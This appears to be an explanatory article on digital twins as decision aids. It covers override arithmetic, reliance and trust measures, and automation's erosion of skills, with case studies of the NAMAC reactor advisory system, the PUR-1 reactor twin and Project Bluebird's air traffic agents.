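One remedy is to raise the warning threshold, which is the probability of a fault at which the system issues a warning. Roulston and Smith model this by letting compliance depend on the threshold. In their simplest version, every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, and the share of warnings that people obey equals the threshold, so people obey 2% of warnings if the threshold is 2%. When acting on a warning costs little, the best threshold is about 58%, close to the 60% that the UK's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather.

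However, raising the threshold recovers only part of the loss. With C/L at 2%, their equation gives an average cost per forecast of 0.02 L if everyone obeys warnings issued at a 2% threshold, but 0.49 L if people obey only 2% of them. Raising the threshold to 58% reduces the higher figure to 0.31 L. When confident forecasts are rare and people tolerate few false alarms, which may be closer to the compressor's situation, the researchers find that adjusting the threshold lowers costs by less than 5%. They also admit that nobody knows much about how compliance really varies with false alarms.

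Roulston and Smith would rather have forecasters state the probability and let users weigh the consequences for themselves. A twin could likewise show "4.5% chance of a fault" instead of a red light. The ship's chief engineer might ignore that figure in open water and act on it in a narrow strait, where a failure would do far more harm.

### When an override helps

Rejecting a recommendation, unlike rejecting a warning, means choosing something else. In the simplest case, there are two options, exactly one is right, and both mistakes are equally harmful. An override then either corrects an error or introduces one, so overrides improve the results only if the twin is wrong in more than half of the cases that the operator overrides.

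The more accurate a twin is, the harder it is for an operator to improve outcomes by overriding it. If a twin is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the operator overrides 100 recommendations at random, she will correct about 10 errors and introduce about 90, so accuracy will fall from 90% to 82%. She will break even only if the twin is wrong in half of the cases she overrides, which is five times its usual error rate.

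An operator's doubts about the twin have the same base-rate problem as an alarm. Suppose she doubts 60% of the twin's wrong recommendations and 5% of its right ones. If the twin is right 90% of the time, then out of 2,000 recommendations she will doubt 120 wrong ones and 90 right ones. The twin is wrong in 57% of the cases she doubts, so she should override it. If an update makes the twin right 95% of the time, she will doubt 60 wrong recommendations and 95 right ones. The twin is then wrong in only 39% of the cases she doubts, so her overrides do harm, although her judgement is as good as before.

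In general, she must be more likely to doubt a wrong recommendation than a right one by a factor greater than the ratio of right to wrong recommendations. She doubts 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones, so her factor is 12. The factor must exceed 9 if the twin is right 90% of the time, 19 if it is right 95% of the time, and 99 if it is right 99% of the time.

If one mistake loses more time than the other, the threshold for overriding the twin is no longer a 50% chance that it is wrong. For example, a needless stop might lose 10 hours and running on with a fault 200. When the twin recommends running on, stopping the machine reduces the expected loss if there is more than a 5% chance that the twin is wrong. When it recommends stopping, running on reduces the expected loss only if that chance is above 95%.

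With three or more options, the operator also has to find the right alternative. If she overrides 100 recommendations, of which 60 are wrong and 40 are right, but chooses correctly in only 30 of the 60 cases, she gains 30 good decisions and loses 40.

To beat the required factor, the operator needs information that the twin doesn't have. If both rely on the same fouled flow meter, she will tend to agree with the twin when it is wrong. A second meter, an unusual noise or knowledge of the ship's route can reveal an error that doesn't show up in the twin's data.

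It also helps her to know where the twin is less reliable. Suppose it is wrong 40% of the time near the coast and 5% of the time in open water. With a factor of 12, her doubts would be correct in 89% of cases near the coast and 39% in open water, so she should act on them only near the coast. One way to find conditions where the twin is unreliable is to vary the details of a case and see whether the recommendation changes. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) does this for language models and grades each recommendation by how widely it holds across the variations. A twin's developers could use the same method, although a stable recommendation can still be wrong.

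Finally, the operator needs time. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator with two minutes' notice cannot do that, and may do better following a rule she and her colleagues agreed in advance. However, Bainbridge also quotes a 1972 account in which people left most of the task assignment to a computer when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy.

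### Measuring appropriate reliance

Suppose two engineers each judge the same 100 cases, again with two options. They first decide alone, then see the twin's recommendation and make a final decision. Both are initially right in the same 75 cases, and the twin is right in 80.

| First judgement | Twin | Cases | A's final decisions that are right | B's final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
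| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 17 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 6 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | | 100 | 78 | 88 |

Recent experiments summarise such results with a handful of measures, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas:

| Measure | How to calculate it | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 86% | 86% |
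| Switch fraction | Switches to the advice ÷ initial disagreements | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Right final decisions after a disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 51% | 80% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Right switches ÷ cases where only the adviser was right | 60% | 85% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right refusals to switch ÷ cases where only the person was right | 40% | 73% |

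RAIR and RSR distinguish the two engineers, but agreement and switching do not. Engineer A switched to the twin's recommendation in 60% of disagreements whether the twin was right or wrong, so she could not tell the difference. She overrode 14 recommendations, of which 6 were wrong, and ended up 2 points below the twin alone. Engineer B also overrode 14, but 11 of those recommendations were wrong, so she ended up 8 points above the twin alone.

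If A cannot tell good advice from bad, she relies on the twin too little, even though she accepted 9 wrong recommendations. Her best policy is to follow the twin in all 35 disagreements, because it is right in 20 of them. She would then accept all 15 wrong recommendations but score 80 instead of 78. The usual definition of appropriate reliance is based on whether the advice was right, so it can misleadingly suggest that she relies on the twin too much.

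*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and wants the best expected outcome. It distinguishes the loss caused by following the adviser too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. Suppose the ideal score here is 90, and the best possible score for someone who follows the twin in 60% of disagreements is 88. Then 2 points of A's 12-point shortfall come from how often she follows the twin, and 10 come from following it in the wrong cases. Urging her to follow the twin more or less often would address only the 2 points.

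RAIR and RSR also leave out the five cases in which the engineer and the twin were both wrong. In a plant, these may be the most dangerous cases, because when both rely on the same faulty instrument, no disagreement prompts a check. All the measures except the agreement and switch fractions also require knowing the right answer, which is easier in an experiment than in a control room.

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures for appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 10 used relative AI reliance (RAIR). Twenty of the 22 tested novices, who may lack the independent knowledge that makes an expert's override useful.

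### Trust and calibration

How much operators say they trust the twin may not show whether they rely on its advice. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. In the review's model, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to reliance, but workload, self-confidence and lack of time can also affect this process.

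Lee and See want trust to match what the machine can do, which they call calibration. Trust can be calibrated on average and still be wrong in each situation. Suppose the pump twin is right 95% of the time in open water and 60% near the coast, and the ship spends a quarter of its time near the coast. An engineer who expects the twin to be right 86% of the time everywhere is well calibrated overall, but trusts it too little in open water and far too much near the coast. Lee and See would say that her trust has poor resolution, because it barely changes when the twin's ability changes a lot. They also want trust to follow changes over time and to be specific to each function, since the twin might estimate wear well but diagnose faults badly.

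They list three kinds of information on which people can base trust: how the system has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for. Trust based only on past performance is fragile. For the pump twin, the three would be its past forecasts, its method of estimating wear, and its intended use, which is scheduling maintenance and not handling emergencies.

Trust may predict behaviour less well than Lee and See's account suggests. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was, on average, quite low. In an experiment on drone security by Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, users gave a chat interface and a dashboard almost the same trust ratings, but chat users were less likely to stick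 to a correct first judgement when the AI was wrong. These findings do not refute Lee and See, who accept that trust guides reliance without determining it, but they do make trust questionnaires a poor substitute for observing what operators do.

An engineer may know exactly how often the twin is right near the coast and still be unable to tell which of today's recommendations is wrong. To decide which to override, she also needs evidence about the pump.

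### Keeping the skill to take over

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation erodes the skills operators need when it fails. Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the machine and take over in emergencies. Manual skills fade without use, and an operator who once brought a process smoothly to a new setting may now make it oscillate. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people build and retain that knowledge by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge warned that the people monitoring automated systems in her day were relying on skills they had learned as manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

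According to the vigilance studies she cites, even motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of monitoring a display on which very little happens. If a computer decides faster than a person and uses more information, nobody can check its decisions in real time. The operator can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable, yet the plant may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

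An advisory twin avoids part of this problem, because the operator still carries out the action. But Bainbridge thought that people who follow advice get no practice in thinking and react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves. In the override calculation, improving the twin raises the factor the operator has to beat, while lack of practice lowers her own factor.

*Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (Shahab, Destro and Braatz, 2025) describes the same danger in drug plants that use twins for automated control. Operators may be needed only when the system fails, after events have already gone beyond what the automation can handle.

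Bainbridge's own paper also cites studies in which automation helped. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots planned further ahead during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was on, perhaps because it freed them to think. Automation can therefore support judgement when the workload is high, even if it weakens skills in the long run.

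Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, accept her argument and add that the usual remedies (training, procedures and better design) can also backfire if they are meant to make people behave more uniformly. They argue that designers never fully foresee how people will have to work, and that systems run because people adapt. They cite anaesthetic teams who had to reconfigure a new monitoring system before each heart operation so they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. On this view, a plant that forbids departures from the twin's advice loses the flexibility it depends on. However, examples of successful adaptation cannot show whether a particular departure helps unless the failures are counted too.

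Most of Bainbridge's remedies involved practice. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if manual control is too risky. Simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than set responses. She also suggested that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

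She noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because operators so rarely have to intervene. The compressor develops a fault about nine times a year. If five crews share the shifts equally, each crew will face a real one less than twice a year.

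## A reactor twin tested in simulation

Serious reactor accidents are too rare to supply test cases, so developers have mostly tested emergency advice systems in simulation. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example, NAMAC, which recommended actions to the operator of a simulated reactor after one of the cooling pumps failed.

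The reactor was Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), which ran in Idaho until 1994. Two main pumps circulated liquid sodium to cool its core. Pump trouble was a realistic choice of accident. Lin (2022), in *Development of A Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System for Advanced Reactors*, counts one major and three minor cases of a main pump binding in the real plant. By 2020 the plant no longer existed, so NAMAC exchanged data only with a simulator. The researchers called its four main parts digital twins, but under the National Academies' definition they were models.

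### From three temperatures to a pump speed

Each of the four parts does one step of the chain that leads from sensor readings to advice:

- **Diagnosis.** The danger in this accident is overheated fuel, but NAMAC has no sensor at the centre of the hottest fuel. A small neural network estimates the temperature there from the sodium temperature at three other places.
- **List of options.** The healthy pump can speed up to make up for the failing one. A search routine lists combinations of a final pump speed and a fuel temperature at which the pump should start to accelerate.
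- **Forecast.** A second neural network predicts the highest fuel temperature that each option would lead to over about 200 seconds. It starts from the diagnosed temperature and how fast that is changing.
- **Ranking.** The last part subtracts each predicted maximum from a safety limit and recommends the option with the largest margin. If no option stays below the limit, NAMAC recommends a scram, which is an emergency shutdown of the reactor.

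A fifth component, the discrepancy checker, runs after the operator acts. It compares the forecast with the temperature that the diagnosis network now reports. If the two differ by more than a set amount, it alerts the operator and recommends a scram, on the grounds that NAMAC no longer models the reactor correctly.

Both networks learned from GOTHIC, an industrial program that simulates the flow of heat and coolant. The researchers ran 1,024 simulated accidents of 200 seconds each. In each, the first pump slowed to half its normal speed over 50 seconds. The runs differed only in the response, which paired one of 32 final speeds for the second pump with one of 32 trigger temperatures.

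### The pump-failure test

The main test used the same accident. The simulated reactor ran steadily until the first pump began to slow. Ten seconds later, the researchers paused the simulator and passed its sensor readings to NAMAC, which recommended immediately raising the second pump to its maximum, 150% of normal speed. The researchers then simulated two cases, one in which the operator followed this advice and one in which she did nothing.

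| | Highest fuel temperature | Compared with the 685 °C limit |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 698.8 °C | 13.8 °C above |
| Advice followed, as NAMAC predicted | 664.1 °C | 20.9 °C below |
| Advice followed, as simulated | 655.5 °C | 29.5 °C below |

The advice kept the fuel below the limit, and the forecast temperature was 8.6 °C too high, a cautious error and a good result for such small networks. But the researchers had accepted a typical error of up to 30 °C, about 5% of the normal fuel temperature, while NAMAC's predicted margin was only 20.9 °C. A forecast could therefore have passed the accuracy test and still been wrong about whether the fuel would stay below the limit.

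The test also compared NAMAC with doing nothing, which is a very weak alternative because EBR-II's emergency procedure told operators to restore normal conditions after a flow problem and to shut the reactor down if they couldn't. NAMAC chose the most forceful option on its list, so a one-line rule ("if one pump slows, run the other at full speed") would have given the same advice and the same 655.5 °C. The test shows that the four parts can work together to reach a sensible answer, but not that the operator needed them to find it.

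### Accidents outside the training domain

Lin and colleagues then varied how quickly the first pump slowed and gave NAMAC between 1 and 10 seconds to collect readings. For each accident, NAMAC predicted whether the fuel would stay below the limit after the recommended action, and they compared this prediction with the simulator's result. They call a safe outcome "positive", so a false positive is the dangerous error, in which NAMAC predicts that the fuel will stay below the limit and it doesn't. A false negative is a needless warning.

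When the pump slowed at the same rate as in training, but for a different time and to a different final speed, NAMAC correctly recognised every safe outcome. It produced a small proportion of false negatives when the pump slowed more gently, and a "significant" false-positive rate when the pump slowed faster, up to ten times the training rate. NAMAC was therefore most likely to give false reassurance in the most severe accidents. *On the Formalization of Development and Assessment Process for Digital Twins* (Lin, Dinh and Bao, 2020), a shorter account of the same work, reports that outside the training domain the advice was either too conservative or could lead to component failure.

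More training on the same accidents didn't help. The researchers trained the forecasting network to several levels of precision and tested each version on unfamiliar accidents. Every version had a typical error above the permitted 30 °C, although they could make the error on the training runs as small as they liked. The training data contained nothing about how the reactor behaves when a pump stops quickly.

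The researchers had switched off the discrepancy checker for these tests. They wrote that, in a false-positive case, the checker would detect an anomaly and recommend an immediate scram. Whether it would do so in time, or at all, depends on the kind of error.

### What the discrepancy checker can catch

The checker works best when the diagnosis is right, the forecast is badly wrong and the temperature rises slowly. Suppose NAMAC predicts a maximum of 660 °C and the diagnosed temperature climbs steadily to 730 °C. The gap shows that something is wrong, and a scram is a reasonable response. Because the checker doesn't need to recognise the accident, it is useful against faults the developers never thought of.

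The checker misses smaller errors that still matter. In their next version of the system, Lin and colleagues set the tolerance at 10% of the starting value, or about 61 °C for the fuel temperature. They chose the figure only for demonstration. If NAMAC predicted 664 °C, as in the pump test, the fuel could settle at 720 °C, 35 °C over the safety limit, without setting off the checker. A false positive therefore does not guarantee an alarm. A second, simpler alarm on the diagnosed temperature would catch this case.

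Some alarms would come too late. In the schedule Lin presented in 2022, the first check comes 40 seconds after the fault and later checks follow every 50 seconds. In the pump test with no action, the fuel temperature peaked 53.5 seconds after the fault. With that timing, the temperature might still be below the predicted maximum at the first check, and the second check would come more than half a minute after the peak. A faster accident could peak before the first check. Checking every second would shorten the delay, but comparing the temperature with the predicted maximum still cannot trigger an alarm before the fuel reaches that maximum.

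The most serious weakness is that the two sides of the comparison are not independent. The forecast starts from the diagnosis, and the checker then tests the forecast against the diagnosis. Suppose a faulty sensor makes the diagnosed temperature 40 °C too low throughout. The forecast may then be about 40 °C too low as well. If NAMAC predicts 660 °C and the fuel really reaches 700 °C, the diagnosis network will report 660 °C and the checker will find perfect agreement. (A sensor that fails after the recommendation affects only one side, so it could cause a needless scram or hide a real problem.)

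An error in the simulator could have the same effect. Both networks learned from GOTHIC how fuel temperature relates to sodium temperature. If the real fuel conducted heat less well than GOTHIC assumed, it would be hotter than either network reported, and there would be no sensor in the fuel to reveal this. The next version of the checker also compared the reactor's forecast power with its measured power. This is a better check because the measurement doesn't pass through the diagnosis network, but it reveals only errors that change the power.

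The checker also cannot show whether the advice was the best available because, like operating records, it provides no information about the options the operator did not take. In the 2022 design, it does not respond when the reactor turns out cooler than predicted, so it does not correct excessive caution.

### What the simulation left out

Lin and colleagues used GOTHIC both to train the networks and to simulate the reactor because they wanted to isolate the networks' errors. This was a sensible first experiment, but the 8.6 °C error measures how closely NAMAC imitated GOTHIC, not how closely it would have predicted EBR-II. The researchers had compared the simplified GOTHIC model with an established reactor code on three accidents and found reasonably good agreement. That is some reason to trust the simulator, but it is not a test of NAMAC.

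The researchers also assumed negligible sensor error and no delay in detecting the accident, neither of which holds in a real plant. When they replaced one of the three temperature readings with an average, NAMAC's diagnosis began to fluctuate within 10 to 20 seconds.

Pausing the simulator excluded both the time NAMAC needed to compute its recommendation and the time an operator would need to read it, question it and act. After the recommendation, only 43.5 seconds remained before the peak it was meant to prevent, and the second pump takes 50 seconds to reach its new speed. If an operator had spent half a minute checking the reasoning, the forecast would no longer have matched the reactor's condition.

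No operator took part. The test simulated following and ignoring NAMAC's advice in two runs of a program, so it provides no evidence about whether people would accept good advice or notice bad advice.

### The improved version

Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021), in *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking*, tried to fix several of these problems. They simulated about 12,000 accidents in which the first pump lost anywhere from none to almost all of its torque (turning force). They also replaced the networks with recurrent ones, which carry information from one moment to the next and so can follow the course of an accident.

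The change made the diagnosis much more accurate on unfamiliar accidents. The researchers trained both kinds of network on accidents in which the pump lost half its torque, then tested them on a 75% loss. The typical error was 4.8 °C for the old kind and 1.2 °C for the new. But the new network was more sensitive to noise. Random noise of 0.1% in the sodium temperature above the core, less than half a degree, raised its typical error on the training accidents from 1.4 °C to 13.9 °C, while the old network's error hardly changed.

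Tuning involved a similar trade-off. An automatic search for the best network settings cut the forecast error from 1.70 °C to 1.18 °C on accidents like those in training, but raised it from 4.43 °C to 6.95 °C on a set with different pump responses. A developer who tested only on the familiar accidents would have chosen the network that was worse for an emergency unlike those in training.

The new ranking was based on more than safety. For each second of the forecast, an option earned 5 points if the fuel temperature was in the best range or 1 point if it was in an acceptable range, and lost 10 points if it was above 685 °C. Options were scored in the same way on how steady they kept the reactor's power and how well they spared the second pump. With this ranking, NAMAC recommended only about 12% more torque than normal in one demonstration, and predicted a maximum fuel temperature of 608.7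 °C.

This scoring is easy to inspect, but it has a problem. An option would lose 150 points for spending ten seconds above the temperature limit instead of in the best range, and 1,000 points for running the pump moderately hard for the whole 250 seconds. Unless an earlier step had removed unsafe options, one that overheats the fuel could rank above one that wears the pump. Lin and colleagues call the scores synthetic and say that real weights should reflect the priorities of the people in charge. A plant would have to settle those priorities before it could use the advice.

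The main assessment covered 46 pump failures of different size and speed. NAMAC's predictions of the effects of its advice met the accuracy requirement in 96% of cases, and its predictions of the resulting score met it in 67%. Errors grew sharply when the pump lost all its torque quickly. In three such cases the fuel-temperature error exceeded the checker's 10% tolerance, which would have led to a scram. The scores for steady power were the least reliable. They improved greatly when the researchers widened the acceptable ranges, although the forecasts themselves were no more accurate.

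NAMAC still gave its advice while the GOTHIC simulator was paused. In the demonstration, the researchers also told it when the first pump's failure would end and how much torque would remain, although they had meant the diagnosis to work this out. A real operator watching a pump slow down doesn't know whether it will level off at 80% or fall to zero, and the right response may depend on which happens. *Using Generative AI to Implement the Discrepancy Checker* (2024) describes a later version of the checker that uses a generative AI model.

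### Twins of physical reactors and test rigs

Since then, several groups have connected models to real equipment. It is easiest to start with a machine that cannot do much harm, such as Idaho State University's AGN-201 teaching reactor. The reactor produces at most 5 watts of heat, according to Enlit World's *First digital twin of a nuclear reactor*, and its twin took more than a dozen tests to bring online. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) calls it the first twin to pilot real-time anomaly detection on a research reactor. The project therefore used live nuclear measurements, which NAMAC never had, but 5 watts is far too little to reproduce an overheating accident.

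Unlike a simulation, a test rig without nuclear fuel lets researchers stop a real pump and measure what happens, but electric heaters do not respond to temperature as a nuclear core does. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Idaho National Laboratory Demonstrates First Digital Twin of a Simulated Microreactor* describes the laboratory's MAGNET rig, which uses electric heaters to imitate a very small reactor. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a physical facility at Texas A&M University with three fluid loops, joined to a digital twin and language models.

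For commercial reactors, the nearest example is a monitoring model. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025) reports that it estimates the distribution of power inside the core of the HPR1000, a large Chinese reactor design, with accuracy acceptable to engineers in core simulations. The review also notes that many machine-learning models need retraining for each new reactor condition and so can't be used in real time, a problem NAMAC's developers would recognise. It suggests a newer kind of network that needs less retraining.

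The most complete link between a model and a working reactor is at Purdue University in Indiana. Its low-power research reactor, PUR-1, was the first in the United States licensed to run on fully digital instruments and controls, which makes a two-way connection much easier. Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026) list 12 requirements for a nuclear twin in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*. They judge that NAMAC meets five, including forecasting and explainability, but lacks the other seven, which include live data, continuous updating, two-way communication and keeping pace with the reactor.

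The PUR-1 twin has all four of these. It combines physics simulations with fast surrogate models, and its designers built it to send recommended actions back to the reactor. Theos and colleagues ran it in step with the reactor over a full operating cycle, estimating the reactor's state and forecasting the near future, and report good agreement with experimental results. Unlike NAMAC's test, this one used measurements from a real reactor, which were independent of the simulator. However, it covered normal operation at low power and tested the twin's forecasts, not its recommendations. The twin's users were a professor and his students in a lab next door, according to Modern Power Systems' *The first nuke experiments of their kind in the USA*, rather than a control-room crew under pressure.

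In July 2026 a team went further and let software adjust the same reactor's power. *Researchers Achieve Remote, Autonomous Power Control Of Research Reactor In Real Time* (Dalton, 2026) reports that the experiment linked supercomputers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a cloud service in Virginia. A model trained by trial and error in a simulation (reinforcement learning) calculated small movements of an auxiliary control rod to smooth out fluctuations in power, and nobody at the reactor moved a control rod by hand. PUR-1's own safety systems could override the software throughout, and unlike NAMAC's discrepancy checker they did not depend on the model's forecasts. But the experiment tested control rather than advice, since the software moved the rod without giving an operator a recommendation to accept or reject.

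## An air traffic twin tested by controllers' instructors

Project Bluebird is a research partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs most of the UK's en route air traffic control. Its researchers built a digital twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages, along with AI agents that direct simulated aircraft inside it. In 2025 they tested two of these agents with an exam that NATS sets its trainee controllers, and the training college's instructors marked the results. These experienced instructors judged how the agents directed the aircraft, whereas the reactor tests compared a temperature with a limit.

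The twin is for training and testing agents, and it does not advise working controllers. NATS's *Project Bluebird* describes agents that advise controllers as a future possibility. The exam therefore provides evidence about whether software can make decisions good enough to recommend, which is only part of an adviser's job.

### How the twin recreates London's airspace

The centre divides its airspace into 32 basic sectors and combines them into 5 to 15 working sectors, depending on traffic. One controller normally directs the aircraft in each working sector and must keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Controllers do this by giving pilots instructions called clearances, such as "climb to 34,000 feet".

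*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) draws on NATS's records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. Radar gives each aircraft's position, height, heading and speed about every six seconds. Other systems supply flight plans, past clearances and "coordinations", the agreements between sectors about where and at what height an aircraft will cross from one to the next. The winds for past days come from a European reconstruction of the weather. Agents receive only a forecast, as a controller would, not the wind that moves the simulated aircraft.

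In replay mode, the twin shows a day's traffic as it happened. Replay is not enough when an agent takes over, because the agent may turn an aircraft that the real controller left alone, and there is no record of where that aircraft would then have gone. The user therefore marks one or more sectors as simulated. Each aircraft follows its recorded path until it comes under the control of a simulated sector. The twin then predicts its path until it leaves the airspace.

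The prediction starts from the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), an industry-standard model that treats a climb or descent as a balance of energy. Leaving out a correction for air temperature, the balance is:

rate of climb = (thrust − drag) × airspeed ÷ weight × share of energy going into height

If drag exceeds thrust, the rate is negative and the aircraft descends. BADA uses the same values for every aircraft of a given type, but two aircraft of the same type rarely fly alike. Controllers don't usually know how heavy an aircraft is, which settings its airline prefers or how quickly its pilot will respond. The researchers replaced BADA's fixed values for thrust, drag and airspeed with distributions learned from past flights. Each draw from these distributions gives a different path that still satisfies the energy equation, and many draws give a range of possible paths. Using the averages instead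 gives a single best guess.

On one week of traffic from July 2019, the model's best guess for descending Boeing 737-800s had an average error of 566 feet a minute in rate of descent, compared with 1,009 for plain BADA. The error in airspeed fell from 23 knots to 17. However, Keane and colleagues say the training data came from July to September 2019, so this test doesn't measure how well the model suits traffic several years later. The model also learns about types of aircraft rather than individual ones. If radar shows a particular 737 climbing slowly, the twin does not yet use that to correct its forecast.

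The two accounts differ on the state of the live data link. Pepper and colleagues describe a feed that already lets the twin copy current traffic with minimal delay. Keane and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, write that the project has gained access to the live stream but is still developing the ability to handle it. The link is one-way by design, so even when finished it would make the twin only a digital shadow. "There's no way in," Richard Cannon of NATS told Karp and Iannotta, who wrote about the project for the magazine *Aerospace America*.

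### The assurance case, piece by piece

Keane and colleagues use an assurance case to argue that the twin can be trusted. Safety engineers have used such cases for decades, and the UK's Civil Aviation Authority recommends them. This one covers the twin's accuracy and fidelity (how realistically and completely it represents the airspace), but not safety.

| Part | Purpose | Example from the airspace case |
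|---|---|---|
| Goal | States what the whole argument must support | The twin is accurate and faithful enough for its intended uses |
| Context | Fixes the terms and limits of the goal | Civil traffic between 19,500 and 66,000 feet; use in training and testing AI agents |
| Strategy | Groups related claims | Compare predicted paths with replayed ones |
| Claim | Narrows the goal to something testable | The twin captures how descents of Boeing 737-800s vary |
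| Evidence | Supports a claim | Simulated descents set beside real ones kept out of training |
| Assumption | States what the evidence takes for granted | Two chosen statistics are suitable measures of the difference |
| Justification | Gives the reason for an assumption | One statistic finds the largest gap; the other is more sensitive to extremes |

The case has four strategies, each dependent on the one before. The first compares the twin's data with the real world, the second its replays with the data, the third its predictions with the replays, and the fourth its agents' performance with people's. An early mistake can spoil a later comparison. For example, NATS's records sometimes list "descend when ready" as "descend now". A simulated aircraft would then descend at once while the real one waited, and the predictor would look wrong because of the mislabelled instruction. The researchers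 use radar to measure how long the real pilot waited, then correct the label.

The exam depends most on the claim that the twin reproduces the flight simulator at NATS's training college. The college logs the clearances its trainees give and the paths the aircraft follow. The researchers started the twin from the same positions, issued the same clearances at the same moments and, every six seconds, measured how far each aircraft was from its position in the log. They set the acceptable error at 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, half the legal separation in each direction. Instructors had suggested these limits because smaller errors were unlikely to create or remove a conflict between aircraft.

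Average errors in all 31 practice exercises were well inside the limits. In the three exam exercises, they ranged from 0.17 to 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and from 10 to 37 feet vertically. Every aircraft stayed within the limits in one exercise, 97.9% did in another and 92.1% in the third. The researchers checked the aircraft outside the limits by hand to see whether the errors had created or removed any conflicts. A check like this is necessary however high the percentages are, because two aircraft that are each 2.5 miles out of position, toward each other, could close a 5-mile gap.

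So this claim has a metric, a threshold and a result, but it compares the twin with another simulator. The claim about real 737 descents has metrics but no threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance for the time an aircraft takes to finish its descent is 0.158, so at some elapsed time the share of simulated aircraft that had finished differed from the share of real ones by about 16 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance is about 32 seconds, which is roughly how far the simulated times would have to shift on average to match the real ones. Keane and colleagues set no level at which the model fails, because BADA predicts a single path and so offers no benchmark for a spread of paths. For now they check whether the distributions look alike and whether new versions of the model improve on old ones. These checks can show progress, but nobody has yet decided what would count as "enough", as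 the goal requires.

The case requires the language model that creates practice traffic from a typed request to meet every basic benchmark, such as including the requested number of aircraft, 100% of the time. GPT-5 did so when software flagged its mistakes and let it try again.

Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin is assured for its intended use. They describe the case as a map of the evidence they still have to produce. Pepper and colleagues, however, call the environment "quantitatively assured", which is hard to reconcile with a case that still lacks some of its thresholds. Both groups also acknowledge that the case treats the twin separately from the agents, although the two together might behave in ways that separate tests would miss.

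### The trainee controllers' exam

New controllers at NATS begin with a five-month course called Area Basic. They learn the theory in a classroom and practise on about 30 simulator exercises in an invented sector called Medway, then sit exams on exercises they have not seen before. The course follows Civil Aviation Authority requirements. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the course for software over a year of workshops with controllers and instructors.

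The tests covered two prototypes, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with controllers and from training materials. Falcon treats the traffic as an optimisation problem. It represents each aircraft's plan as a series of points and heights, then repeatedly varies the plans and favours the better ones to find efficient paths that keep aircraft apart.

Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exam exercises. An instructor watched each run, wrote a report and graded four areas, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then considered all of an agent's reports and judged each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There was no numerical pass mark, but a candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass. An assessor may forgive a small isolated slip but not a pattern of errors.

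Grades like these are useful only if instructors largely agree. To check this, the researchers replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors score each one independently. The Spearman correlation between pairs of instructors, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.59. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Seven instructors scoring at random would average a W of about 0.14. The instructors were about as consistent in scoring agents as in scoring people, so the unfamiliar agents did not seem to confuse them.

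This is real agreement, but one instructor's grade is a noisy measurement. As a rough guide, two people whose rankings correlate at 0.59 will disagree on the order of about three in ten pairs of runs. The assessor's review of all three reports should reduce the noise, though the researchers did not measure how often two assessors would agree on the verdict.

Both agents failed in January 2025. The researchers revised Hawk and tested it again in August.

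| Agent and date | Satisfactory areas | Unsatisfactory areas |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

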